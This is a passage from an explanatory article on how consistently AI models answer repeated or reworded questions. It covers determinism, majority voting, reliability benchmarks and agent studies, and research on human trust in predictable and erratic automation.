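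Xin and colleagues noted in November 2026 that many fast routines already give the same result in any batch. Answers can still vary because the server chooses between routines according to the size of the batch. Their method keeps those choices the same for every batch and changes nothing else. In their tests with two larger models, users waited 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal for each token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times under the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, a similar program. If other developers can reproduce those figures, speed will no longer be a good reason to do without repeatable answers.

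The guarantee still covers only identical text, sent to the same model on the same hardware and software. Gond and colleagues reported in January 2026 that most people who used deterministic modes did so for debugging and checking, not for serving customers. *Stochastic CHAOS* argues against determinism, and Gond and colleagues agree that variation helps with creative work, which is a good reason to make it optional.

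### What determinism can't fix

Even if a company overcomes all these difficulties and its model always gives the same answer to the same text, the answers are not necessarily any better. Tool A from the earlier example had a 90% chance of being right on every question. If its random draws were fixed, each question would have one permanent answer, and on average 90% of those answers would be right. Tool A would then be much like tool B, which always failed on the same questions, and asking again would no longer reveal its mistakes.

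Rewording a question can still change the answer, and determinism can make this effect larger. Suppose a model must choose between approving and refusing a refund. With one wording of the request, approval scores 2.0 and refusal 1.9. With another, the scores are reversed. At temperature 1, the first wording leads to approval 52% of the time and the second 48%, so the wording hardly matters. At temperature 0 on a deterministic server, the first wording always leads to approval and the second always leads to refusal.

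### Majority voting

Another remedy uses the variation by having a program send the same question several times and keep the most common answer. Three independent attempts raise tool A's accuracy to 97.2%, which is the 72.9% chance (0.9³) that all three are right plus the 24.3% chance (3 × 0.9² × 0.1) that exactly two are. Five attempts raise it to 99.1%.

Voting helps only if the attempts can differ. Three attempts at temperature 0 on a deterministic server would produce the same answer three times, so a developer can't combine voting with strict determinism unless each attempt uses a different seed or wording.

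Voting also works only if the tool is usually right about the question. A hypothetical tool C is right 98% of the time on 90 easy questions and 18% of the time on 10 hard ones, so its overall accuracy is 90%, the same as tools A and B. If every question has two possible answers, voting has very different effects on the three tools.

| Accuracy | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 90% | 90% | 90% |
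| Majority of 3 | 97.2% | 90% | 90.7% |
| Majority of a very large number | Nearly 100% | 90% | 90% |

With three votes, tool C makes almost no mistakes on the easy questions, but its accuracy on the hard ones falls from 18% to 8.6%, because the occasional right answer is usually outvoted. With enough votes it gets every hard question wrong every time, just like tool B. Like averaging, voting removes noise but not bias, so it can't help when the tool's usual answer is wrong. For example, when the small model Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option under all five styles of prompt, voting across those prompts would have produced the same wrong option.

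Three attempts also cost about three times as much as one. The program has to recognise when two answers agree, which is easy for a risk category but difficult for a page of advice. An agent has to take the vote before it acts, because three attempts at issuing a refund might issue three refunds.

### Leaving exact work to ordinary code

Some tasks don't need a language model's judgement. The model in the embolism test could state the points for each finding but didn't put patients in the same risk category each time. A developer could use the model only to pick out the findings from a doctor's notes and have a few lines of ordinary code add up the points, which would give the same total every time for the same findings.

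The model can still make mistakes in its part of the job. If it misses the heart rate of the 72-year-old patient who is coughing up blood, the code will correctly add the remaining 1 and 2 to get 3. That total is below the range for intermediate risk, and the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake.

The developer also has to make sure that the code runs. If the model decides when to use a calculator, that decision depends on the tokens it generates, so it may use the calculator in one run and guess in the next. Some models let developers force the use of a tool, but Anthropic removed this option from Claude Opus 5.5 and advises developers to explain in the prompt when the tool applies. A safer design puts the calculation in a separate program that always adds up the list of findings. This works only for tasks with a rule that somebody can write down, and nobody has such a rule for explaining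 the result to a frightened patient.

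## How much current AI models vary when measured

The newest language models seldom get an easy question wrong, but they are noticeably worse at getting it right every time they are asked. Google DeepMind measured the difference in Humanity's First Exam, which it released on 24 November 2026. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

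### Sixteen right answers in a row

Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

Kelly and colleagues gave the questions to 18 models and scored their answers in two ways. The lenient score requires only one success in four attempts. The strict score requires right answers to all four questions in a family on all four attempts, or 16 in total. The top five models all got 100% on the lenient score but averaged 85.8% on the strict one.

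OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with a strict score of 92.4%. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, got 80.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7%, as Faisal reports. The weakest model could do nearly everything in the exam, with a lenient score of at least 98.5%, but its strict score was 18.6%, so it could be relied on for less than a fifth of the exam.

On a single attempt, Astra answered 97.8% of the questions correctly. If each answer independently had that chance of being correct, Astra would get 16 in a row right about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). If it always failed a few whole families and never failed the others, its strict score would be 97.8%. Its actual strict score of 92.4% is closer to the second figure, so its failures must be concentrated in a minority of families. Astra is therefore more like tool B in the earlier example, which always failed on the same questions, than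 tool A, which could fail on any question.

Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of all the models' wrong answers. These included misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Images appear in 316 of the 544 questions, or 58%. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols. Models are therefore likely to make fewer mistakes than the overall scores suggest when used only for text, and more when used for tasks such as counting boxes on a warehouse shelf.

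An occasional wrong answer lowers the strict score sharply. The researchers sampled each question six times. If they estimated the chance of four successes by counting groups of four answers, as Yao and colleagues did for customer-service agents, then a question with five right answers and one wrong one has 5 all-correct groups out of 15. One wrong answer among a family's 24 would then cut its score from 1 to one third. Such fractional scores would explain why 92.4% of 136 families is not a whole number.

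Newspapers and websites have misreported these figures. Rojas (2026) wrote in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that "one in thirteen easy questions" trips up the best model on repeated tries. The 7.6% behind that phrase is the share of families the model failed, and passing a family takes 16 right answers. Astra got about one in 45 individual answers wrong.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

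The exam doesn't contain ordinary easy questions, so even once in 45 is not Astra's error rate on those. Kelly and colleagues tried each candidate seed question four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one of the 20 attempts failed, because a question that every model always gets right can't reveal any difference between them.

The filter changes the mix of questions a great deal. Suppose all five models have a 99.9% chance of answering a question correctly. The chance of at least one failure in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or 2%, so the filter will almost certainly discard it. A question that they get right 90% of the time has an 88% chance of being kept. If the researchers started with 1,000 questions of the first kind and 100 of the second, they would keep about 20 of the first and 88 of the second.

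The exam's questions were also unusual. Their categories came from widely shared social-media posts about AI blunders, and reviewers kept a question only if failing it would look absurd. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but such questions aren't typical of everyday work. On ordinary easy questions, the best models' error rate is probably well below 2%, though the exam can't show how far below.

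The choice of models for the filter may have affected the ranking too. Two of the five came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the filter had more chances to find questions that Google's and Anthropic's models get wrong. If new models share some weaknesses with older ones from the same company, this would have favoured OpenAI, whose models took the first two places. The size of that advantage is unknown and might be small.

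None of this removes the difference between the lenient and strict scores, since both come from the same questions.

### Agents that repeated the same task

An exam question takes one reply, but AI agents work in many steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, dating from March 2024 to May 2026. They used two sets of tasks and ran every task five times.

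The first set, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding a fact on the web or working something out from a spreadsheet. The second set comes from τ-bench, in which an agent changes and cancels flights for simulated customers. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

Their consistency score for a task compares the variance in an agent's results with the largest variance possible. With a success rate of p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. The score is 1 minus the variance divided by this maximum, which simplifies to (2p − 1)².

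With five runs, a task can get only three scores. It scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Five runs also make agents look slightly more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but it will sometimes produce five identical results by luck, and its average over many such tests would be 0.2.

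The 2026 conference version of the study corrects a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated this score, so consistency figures quoted from the preprint may be wrong.

Consistency was low for all 15 models. Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability, an average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. When agents repeated a task, they took fairly similar kinds of action, but the order varied much more. The amount of computing they used for the same task also varied widely.

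Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways and so varies more in which one it tries. The team concludes on the project's website, Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, that making models larger won't be enough to solve the problem.

Part of this result has a less worrying explanation. The consistency score counts steady failure the same as steady success, and smaller models fail more. Imagine two models that both always solve 40 tasks out of 100. The small one never solves any of the other 60, while the large one has an 80% chance of solving each.

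| Result | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one attempt | 40% | 88% |
| Consistency score | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Tasks solved in all five runs, on average | 40% | 60% |

The small model is much more consistent, but anyone who needs the work done would choose the large one, even if they needed five successes in a row. As models improve, they sometimes solve tasks they used to fail every time, which lowers their consistency before raising it. Some models in the study became more consistent as GAIA's tasks got harder, most likely because they failed the harder tasks every time.

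The Princeton team also found that every model had a substantially higher chance of solving a task at least once across repeated runs than of solving it every time. A task that a model always fails lowers both chances equally, so the difference must come from tasks that it solves on some runs but not others.

Differences in settings make the models harder to compare. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, which leaves only the smaller variation caused by things like server load. Models that reason before answering don't have that option, so the researchers ran them with their makers' default settings. These models were generally more reliable even though the defaults might have made them look less consistent, which makes the finding more convincing.

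Some of the measured variation may have come from outside the agents. GAIA tasks use the live web, where a page can change or fail to load between runs. In τ-bench, the customer is simulated by software that follows written instructions about how to talk, and it can explain the same problem differently each time. Real customers do that too, so the result is still relevant to a business, but it doesn't purely measure how the agent treats identical cases. With only 26 airline tasks, each one counts for nearly 4% of a model's score, so small differences between models mean little.

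### The same questions every day for ten weeks

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff then annotated the repeated answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

Full Fact counts an answer as consistent if it stays materially the same over time and when someone asks in a different way. It found only a handful of clear failures, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. On many questions the chatbots were reliably accurate, and none repeated the central piece of misinformation on the more sensitive subjects.

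The more common problems were that chatbots presented outdated information as current and that several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. A chatbot that gives a Scottish user the English rule every day for ten weeks shows bias without noise, so it would pass Full Fact's consistency test.

Asking a chatbot the same question every day is closer to a user's experience than running a model five times in an afternoon, but it makes the cause of a change harder to find. An answer can differ from yesterday's because of chance, because the company updated the chatbot, or because a newspaper published something overnight. Sometimes the answer should change, for instance after the government raises a benefit.

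### A thousand runs of a legal task

Lawyers care particularly about consistency because treating like cases alike is part of what they mean by justice. In December 2025 the National Law Review published *Same Question, Different Answers*, a summary of 12,000 tests (not the paraphrasing study of the same title mentioned earlier). The author gave legal tasks to four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4) and ran each task 1,000 times with settings chosen to make the answers as consistent as possible.

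Answers with the same meaning counted as a match even if their wording differed, such as "No" and "Unenforceable" for a question about a contract clause. The ranges in this table run from the least to the most consistent model.

| Type of task | Complex tasks | Simpler tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (multiple choice) | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Analysis of new facts | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Research and citation | Below 26% | 21–75% |

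The simpler tasks had fewer and shorter parts, so one of the author's main recommendations is to split up long requests. Each part adds another chance for the answer to differ. If a task has five parts and a model gives its usual answer to each one 90% of the time, it will give its usual answer to all five only 59% of the time.

The low figures for analysis and research also reflect a demanding standard, under which two answers to a complex task agreed only if both the reasoning and the outcome matched. Two research memos that cite different but equally good cases would presumably fail that test, although a partner might be happy with either. The multiple-choice tasks leave no room for such harmless differences, which may partly explain their near-perfect scores. But identical prompts also produced different legal conclusions, which matter to a client who needs to know whether a non-compete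 clause is enforceable. Even the best model's conclusions on the simpler tasks were inconsistent about once in 15 attempts.

A thousand runs give a figure for a single task that is precise to within about three percentage points. But if each run counts as one test, 12,000 tests cover only three tasks for each of the four models, even if each task had several parts. Three tasks are a narrow basis for conclusions about legal work in general, and all four models are well behind the current ones. The results therefore don't reliably show how often a lawyer's AI tool would contradict itself today, but they are good evidence that consistency depends on the type of task. This fits Rabanser and colleagues' finding that agents improved more on structured airline requests than on open-ended ones.

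### Rewording and the scoring method

Researchers disagree about how strongly rewording a question affects current models, and much of the disagreement is about scoring.

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, treat sensitivity to wording as a real property of models that developers should measure. They had models sort texts into categories and measured how much a model's choices changed when they rephrased the prompt. This measure doesn't require an answer key because it compares the model's choices only with one another.

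In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 prompt templates with seven models on six benchmarks, and concluded that much of the models' apparent sensitivity to wording came from crude scoring. If one wording of a question leads a model to answer "New York City" and another leads it to answer "NYC", a program that checks letter by letter for "New York City" will mark the second answer wrong. Some tests compare the probabilities that the model gives to each listed option instead of scoring its written reply. When Hua and colleagues had another language model judge whether the replies were correct, scores varied much less between wordings, and the ranking of the models became more stable.

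This objection matters for some tests but not others. GAIA compares an agent's final answer with the correct text, allowing for a few differences in format, so rewording a question might lower the score by changing only how the agent phrases its answer. τ-bench checks whether the customer's booking is correct in the database at the end, which the agent's phrasing can't directly affect. Crude scoring also can't easily explain the 21-point change in the embolism test when the same patients were described differently, since a scoring program is unlikely to confuse "low" risk with "high".

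Rabanser and colleagues found that models differed widely in how well they handled reworded prompts, and that the latest models were modestly better. Most models performed well even when the software around them failed, such as when a search timed out. Surprisingly, casual messages with typing errors reduced their performance more.

Their measure has two weaknesses, which skew its results in different directions. It divides an agent's average accuracy on reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals, and counts any result above 1 as 1. One weakness is that this makes agents look steadier than they are. If rewording 100 tasks makes an agent fail 10 that it used to solve and solve 10 that it used to fail, the measure shows perfect robustness, even though 20 of the 100 customers would have got a different result.

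However, rewording a request can change the task. The researchers had GPT-4o write five new versions of each request. One original request asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewording says that the tower is in France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the country or its capital. An agent would hardly be at fault for handling these two versions differently. Other rewordings may omit a detail and make the task harder, in which case the agent would be blamed for a bad paraphrase.

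Together, these studies indicate that older tests probably overstated how often a change of wording turns a right answer into a wrong one, but the effect remains when scoring errors are unlikely.

### People and models on the same cases

The best model gets 92.4% on easy questions, but people make mistakes on them too. Humanity's First Exam selected questions that people could answer and models had failed. Four people answered each seed question, and the researchers kept it only if at least three were right. Even after this filter, the human raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt, as Faisal reports, while Astra, the best model, got 97.8% on the exam as a whole.

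That comparison is about accuracy. The human figure of 90.8% comes from a single attempt per person, so there is no human equivalent of the strict score. A person with an independent 90.8% chance on every question would get 16 right in a row only 21% of the time. Real people would almost certainly do better, because their mistakes probably cluster as Astra's do, but we can't tell how much better from single attempts. People typically get over 90% of GAIA's tasks right, but that figure also comes from a single attempt.

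To find out whether people or models vary more, researchers need to give both the same cases at least twice. Many early studies of AI marking checked whether a model's marks correlated with a human examiner's, but disagreement between the two includes noise from both. Suppose an examiner's marks for the same script have a standard deviation of 3 and a model's have one of 4. If neither is biased, the difference between their marks will have a standard deviation of 5, since 3² + 4² = 5². It would also be 5 if the examiner's standard deviation were 4 and the model's were 3, so the difference doesn't show which of them varies more.

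Researchers on marking have begun to measure an AI's agreement with human marks separately from its consistency with itself. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) does this for handwritten university exams. It follows a recommendation by Emirtekin, whose 2025 review of 49 studies found that the reliability of AI marking depends on the model, the prompt, the form of the answers and how specific the marking scheme is. A general claim that AI marks more consistently than teachers, or less consistently, would therefore need evidence from many kinds of exam.

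The legal article that reports the 12,000 tests argues that human judges' inconsistency follows patterns with physical and psychological causes, while a model's is random and has no discernible trigger. This contrast is weaker than it sounds, because one of the article's examples of human inconsistency, the link between judges' politics and their rulings, is a lasting difference between judges. Running one model 1,000 times corresponds to showing one judge the same file repeatedly, and the evidence about what makes an individual judge change their mind is thin, as the parole study suggests.

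Setting figures from separate studies side by side doesn't solve the problem, partly because researchers calculate consistency in different ways. Two hypothetical tools, one with a 90% chance of being right on every question and one with a 99% chance, would get these results:

| Measure | 90% tool | 99% tool |
|---|---|---|
| Two attempts both right or both wrong | 82% | 98% |
| Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score | 0.64 | 0.96 |
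| 16 right answers in a row | 19% | 85% |

A newspaper could truthfully describe the first tool as 82% consistent or as failing 81% of the time.

Two results from medicine are hard to compare, although both measure the share of cases in which two judgements matched. In Elmore and colleagues' study, pathologists put a skin biopsy in the same class twice in 67% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.8 put a patient in the same risk category twice in 73.4%. The model was more likely to match by luck because it had three categories to choose from and the pathologists had five. The pathologists also had deliberately difficult slides, while the model had a published rule whose points it could recite.

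## Why people find a predictable tool easier to trust

People generally find a tool easier to trust when they can predict what it will do. If a doctor knows that a language model puts about a quarter of patients in a different risk category on a second run, whether she acts on its next answer, checks it or ignores it depends partly on how much she trusts the model.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, unlike reliance, which is something people do. *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that many later researchers have followed, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine.

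Trust makes people more likely to rely on a tool but doesn't guarantee that they will. A factory operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because she has no time to set it up. Another may doubt the controller but use it anyway because he trusts his own skill even less.

People can also trust a machine too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew didn't intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Good designers therefore try to match people's trust to what the machine can do, which sometimes means lowering it.

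Some philosophers would say that none of this is trust. In "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), Annette Baier argued that trusting people means depending on their goodwill, whereas we can rely on their habits without trusting them. Her example was Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours could use his regular routine as a clock. They might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he wouldn't have let them down.

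Lee and See accept that loyalty and benevolence are central to trust between people, and that machines have no intentions. They still speak of trust in machines because a machine built for a purpose reflects its designers' intentions, and because users tend to attribute motives to machines that seem human, such as those that speak.

The first reason is stronger, although it is arguably a reason to trust the company rather than the chatbot. The second explains why people feel trust towards a chatbot, but it doesn't show that the feeling is appropriate. For most practical purposes, users of an AI tool, like Kant's neighbours, need to know what it will do, and its goodwill is irrelevant.

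### Performance, process and purpose

According to Lee and See, trust in a machine depends on three kinds of information. Performance is what the machine does, including how competent and predictable it has been. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the user is using it as they intended.

A doctor using a calculator for the revised Geneva score has three reasons to trust it. It has always added up correctly, she can read the list of points, and she knows that the score is meant for suspected embolisms. She has to judge a general-purpose chatbot mainly by its past answers, because she can't follow the calculations that produce an answer and the company didn't design it for embolisms in particular. Lee and See report that trust with a single basis tends to be fragile. If they are right, a few erratic answers should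 damage trust in a chatbot more than trust in a calculator.

Predictability is mainly an aspect of performance, but it isn't the same as doing the job well. Operators can lose trust in a machine that performs well if it doesn't behave as they expected.

Researchers disagree about when predictability matters most. One theory of personal relationships holds that trust starts with predictable behaviour, then becomes a belief that the person is dependable, and ends in faith. Bonnie Muir expected trust in machines to develop in the same order. When she and Neville Moray tested this in an experiment published in 1996, they found the reverse, with faith coming first. Lee and See attribute this to the operators having read what the machine was for before they saw it work.

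Jieun Lee (2020) repeated the experiment in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* and got a third result, in which dependability was the best predictor of overall trust at every stage. But her questionnaire measured dependability by asking how far people could count on a pump to do its job, which is close to asking whether they trusted it. Answers about dependability and predictability were also strongly correlated, and she analysed data from only nine people, so the study can't really separate the effects of these two qualities.

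### Trust before and after a pump fault

In 1992, Lee and Moray ran one of the first experiments to track trust as it changed. Participants ran a simulated milk pasteurising plant and could set each of its two pumps and its heater to automatic or manual. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that after 10 practice trials, each person completed 50 more over three days, rating their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. A pump failed to respond accurately in trial 26 and again in trial 40. Trust rose gradually while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

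Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings, which Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, later adapted for fighter pilots. With the constants multiplied out, the original is:

trust now = 0.570 × previous trust − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × previous fault + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × previous performance

Performance is the plant's output as a percentage of the best possible. The faults came in four sizes, with average errors of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%, which count as 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the equation.

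Suppose the largest fault lasts one trial and the operator keeps performance steady. Trust immediately falls by 0.740 × 4, or about 3 points. One trial later it is still 0.5 points lower than it would have been without the fault, and after another trial it is 0.3 points lower. If the fault continues instead, trust keeps falling until it is about 4.1 points lower. In the equation, only better performance can then raise trust, and each 10-percentage-point increase in output eventually adds about 1.1 points.

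This fits what Lee and See report about lasting faults, which reduce trust until operators understand them and learn to work around them. In the equation, though, the effect of a brief fault fades completely, whereas the operators' trust didn't fully recover when the pump improved. One possible reason is that people who have switched to manual control can't see that the automatic controller is working again.

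Trust also affected what the operators did. In a further experiment in his thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) modelled each person's use of the automatic controllers from their trust, their confidence in their own control and their individual leanings. The model explained between 61% and 87% of the variation. In another of his experiments, operators monitored controllers more often when they distrusted them. Extra monitoring is a sensible response to a fault, but it takes time away from other work.

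### Constant errors and random errors

The 1992 experiment shows that faults reduce trust, but not whether unpredictable faults reduce it more than constant ones. Moray told Raeth and Reising that each fault combined a constant error with random variation, so the operators experienced both at once.

Muir and Moray separated the effect of a fault's size from the effect of its predictability. As Lee and See summarise the evidence, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant one. They explain that operators can develop a strategy for a systematic fault. If a pump always delivers 10% more than requested, an operator who wants 20 litres a second can ask for about 18.2.

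Jieun Lee's replication casts some doubt on this. Her pumps were either exact, always 10% too high, or randomly wrong with a standard deviation of 2%. The type of pump error had no significant effect on overall trust. Operators scored higher with the random pump (95.1) than with the constant one (90.8), which isn't surprising because the random pump's typical error was much smaller.

A display that showed a randomly wrong pump rate did reduce trust. Average trust was 83.0 out of 100 with an accurate display and 74.9 with the random one. It was about 79 with a display that was always 10% too high, though the study reports no significant difference for that case.

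Nine people are too few to rule out a moderate effect of random pump errors. The constant error may also have failed to help because people hadn't worked out what it was. Nine of the twelve original participants said they had noticed errors but couldn't describe how the pump's faults differed from the display's. An error can follow a simple rule and still be unpredictable to a user who doesn't know the rule. In an experiment cited by Lee and See, people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand, which supports this explanation.

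There is better evidence that failures affect trust more than successes do. In each of 40 trials, Yang and colleagues showed 75 people a series of pictures and asked them which of two images they had seen. After choosing, each person received a recommendation from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They could then change their answer before rating their trust in the aid. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more than a right one raised it.

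How much people's trust in the aid changed also depended on their own answers. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong, and a correct one raised trust more when the person had first chosen the wrong picture. Two people using equally accurate aids could therefore trust them to different degrees because of their own mistakes.

### What it is worth to know where a tool fails

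Predictable errors have a practical advantage even for a user who has no feelings about the tool. Imagine an AI tool that does 100 tasks and gets 10 wrong. Checking a task takes one minute and always catches an error. Each missed error wastes 20 minutes.

Suppose a tool makes 10 errors in 100 tasks, each check costs 1 unit, and each missed error costs 20. If the errors are confined to 10 tasks that the user can recognise in advance, she can check only those, at a total cost of 10. If they can fall anywhere, checking every task costs 100 and checking none costs 200. Checking half the tasks at random costs 50 for the checks and, on average, 100 for the five errors she misses, or 150 in total.

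She should check a task whenever the chance of an error times 20 is more than 1, or in other words, when the chance is above 5%. She can use this rule to compare tools that differ in accuracy.

| Errors in 100 tasks | Where they fall | Cheapest policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 recognisable tasks | Check those 10 | 10 |
| 10 | Anywhere | Check everything | 100 |
| 3 | Anywhere | Check nothing | 60 |
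| 1 | Anywhere | Check nothing | 20 |

A tool that is right 99% of the time but makes errors in unpredictable places takes twice as much effort to use as one that is right 90% of the time and fails only where the user expects. The more accurate tool is still better for anyone who can't tell which tasks are risky.

These figures assume that the user is right about where the tool fails. If she checks 10 tasks and they contain only 8 of the 10 errors, the checks add 10 to her total and the two missed errors add 40. The total of 50 is five times the ideal, though still half the total for checking everything. Until she learns the pattern, she is no better off than if the errors fell at random.

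Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this mechanism in a 2019 experiment. People worked with a simulated AI adviser and had to learn from experience when to accept or override its recommendations. They did better when the adviser's errors followed a simple rule than when the errors were partly random. With partly random errors, even someone who had found the rule couldn't always tell when to override the adviser.

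With a tool like tool B, which always failed on the same 10 questions, users who keep asking new questions need to recognise what those 10 have in common. A list of the 10 isn't enough to help them spot others of the same kind. If the 10 have nothing obvious in common, users can predict failures on new questions no better than if the tool failed at random.

### Guessing from one answer to the next

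People try to work out what a tool is good at from a few of its answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give an example of how this can go wrong. One model can answer only arithmetic questions. A second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model does at least as well as the first on any fixed set of questions. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may reasonably assume that it can do all easier mathematics too. If she gives it equal numbers of the three kinds of question, it will get a third of them wrong, while a user who gives the first model only arithmetic will see no errors.

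To find out how people generalise, the researchers asked participants to estimate the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A small language model trained on the judgements could predict fairly well which pairs would change people's minds. It predicted an average chance of a change of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People were especially likely to lower their expectations when the model they were judging got something easy wrong, since they assumed it would also fail at harder things.

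The assumption that someone who answers one question correctly will also get related questions right works well for people but less well for language models. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, worked out which position a player would end up in after several swaps in a football match, then failed on an almost identical puzzle about another player. It also answered an economics question that involved a calculation but got a simple arithmetic question wrong. In both cases, the first answer had made people more confident that the model would get the second question right.

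Vafa and colleagues compared predictions of what people would expect from eight models with the models' real answers. When trusting a wrong answer and doubting a right one counted equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. They also calculated a score for a cautious user, who would use a model only if she were at least 99% sure of its answer, so that trusting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as doubting a right one. On this score GPT-4 came last, with 0.379, and a far weaker model called Alpaca came first, with 0.392. The researchers conclude that more capable models can give people false confidence.

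The difference is too small to conclude much about capable models. The cautious score is roughly 1 minus people's average confidence in the answers that turned out to be wrong, so that confidence was a little over 60% for both models. With only 500 pairs of questions in the comparison, the order of the two could easily be due to chance. More worryingly, people's expectations poorly predicted the failures of all eight models.

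All eight are now old, and people have had years to learn what chatbots are like. But current models still fail on tasks that users wouldn't think to check, such as the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam. Someone who has watched a model write a working program has little reason to check its count of the coffee mugs.

### A tool that always fails in the same way

Predictability is not enough to make a tool trustworthy, because a tool can be consistently wrong. A program that rates every patient as being at low risk of an embolism is completely predictable, but no doctor should trust it to assess a 72-year-old who is coughing up blood.

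People can more easily trust a tool by the right amount when they can predict what it will do. Lee and See define trust as an expectation that the tool will help. A doctor who knows this program can be certain that it won't help, and so has no reason to trust it.

A predictable failure still has an advantage over an erratic one because it lets people limit their distrust to the part that fails. In the pasteurising experiments, a fault in one controller didn't reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Similarly, someone who learns that a chatbot always gives the English rule to Scottish users can stop asking it about Scotland and keep using it for questions about England.

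Operators can correct for the pump that always delivers 10% too much, because its output still depends on the amount they request. The embolism program gives the same answer for sick and healthy patients, so doctors can't correct its errors or use its answer to tell which patients are sick.

Predictable success can also be dangerous because people stop checking for failures. Lee and See describe experiments in which people with other tasks missed failures in highly reliable automation, while people whose only job was to watch it caught almost all of them. Experienced pilots did no better, and neither did people who faced only rare faults.

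Part of this may be reasonable. By the 5% rule, a user shouldn't check a tool that fails once in 100 tasks, even though she will miss the one failure. But this assumes that the error rate stays at 1%, and someone who never checks won't notice if an update raises it to 10%.

Occasional manual work seems to help people notice when automation fails. In one flight simulation that Lee and See describe, an automated system normally monitored an engine display. Participants who had to take over the monitoring for 10 minutes were substantially better afterwards at noticing when the automation failed. A hospital could try something similar by having doctors score a few patients by hand before they see the model's answer.

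## Whether people forgive humans more readily than machines

According to a common view in psychology, people lose more confidence in a machine than in a person after the same mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, illustrate this with a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. Most drivers would shrug off the mistake if it was their own, but many would be reluctant to keep using a navigation system that had made it.

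The claim is about how far confidence falls after a mistake, so a general preference for people is not evidence for it. A patient might prefer a human doctor and still be just as forgiving of a computer. Another might lose more confidence in a computer than in a doctor after a similar error, but still trust the computer more because she trusted it so much to begin with.

### Betting on a formula or a person

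Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,367 people in total. They used "algorithm" to mean any evidence-based formula or rule, and "algorithm aversion" to mean choosing a human forecaster over an algorithm that forecasts better. Formulas often outperform experts, so this aversion can lead to worse decisions.

In the first experiment, participants played admissions officers at a business school. They read the details of real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each applicant's percentile rank among their classmates. The researchers had built a statistical model to predict the same rankings from the same details.

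The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 forecasts and learned after each how the applicant had done. Another saw the model's forecasts with the real results, and a third saw the model's forecasts alongside their own. The control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for all of the next 10 applicants, and then forecast those applicants themselves. The bonus paid a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

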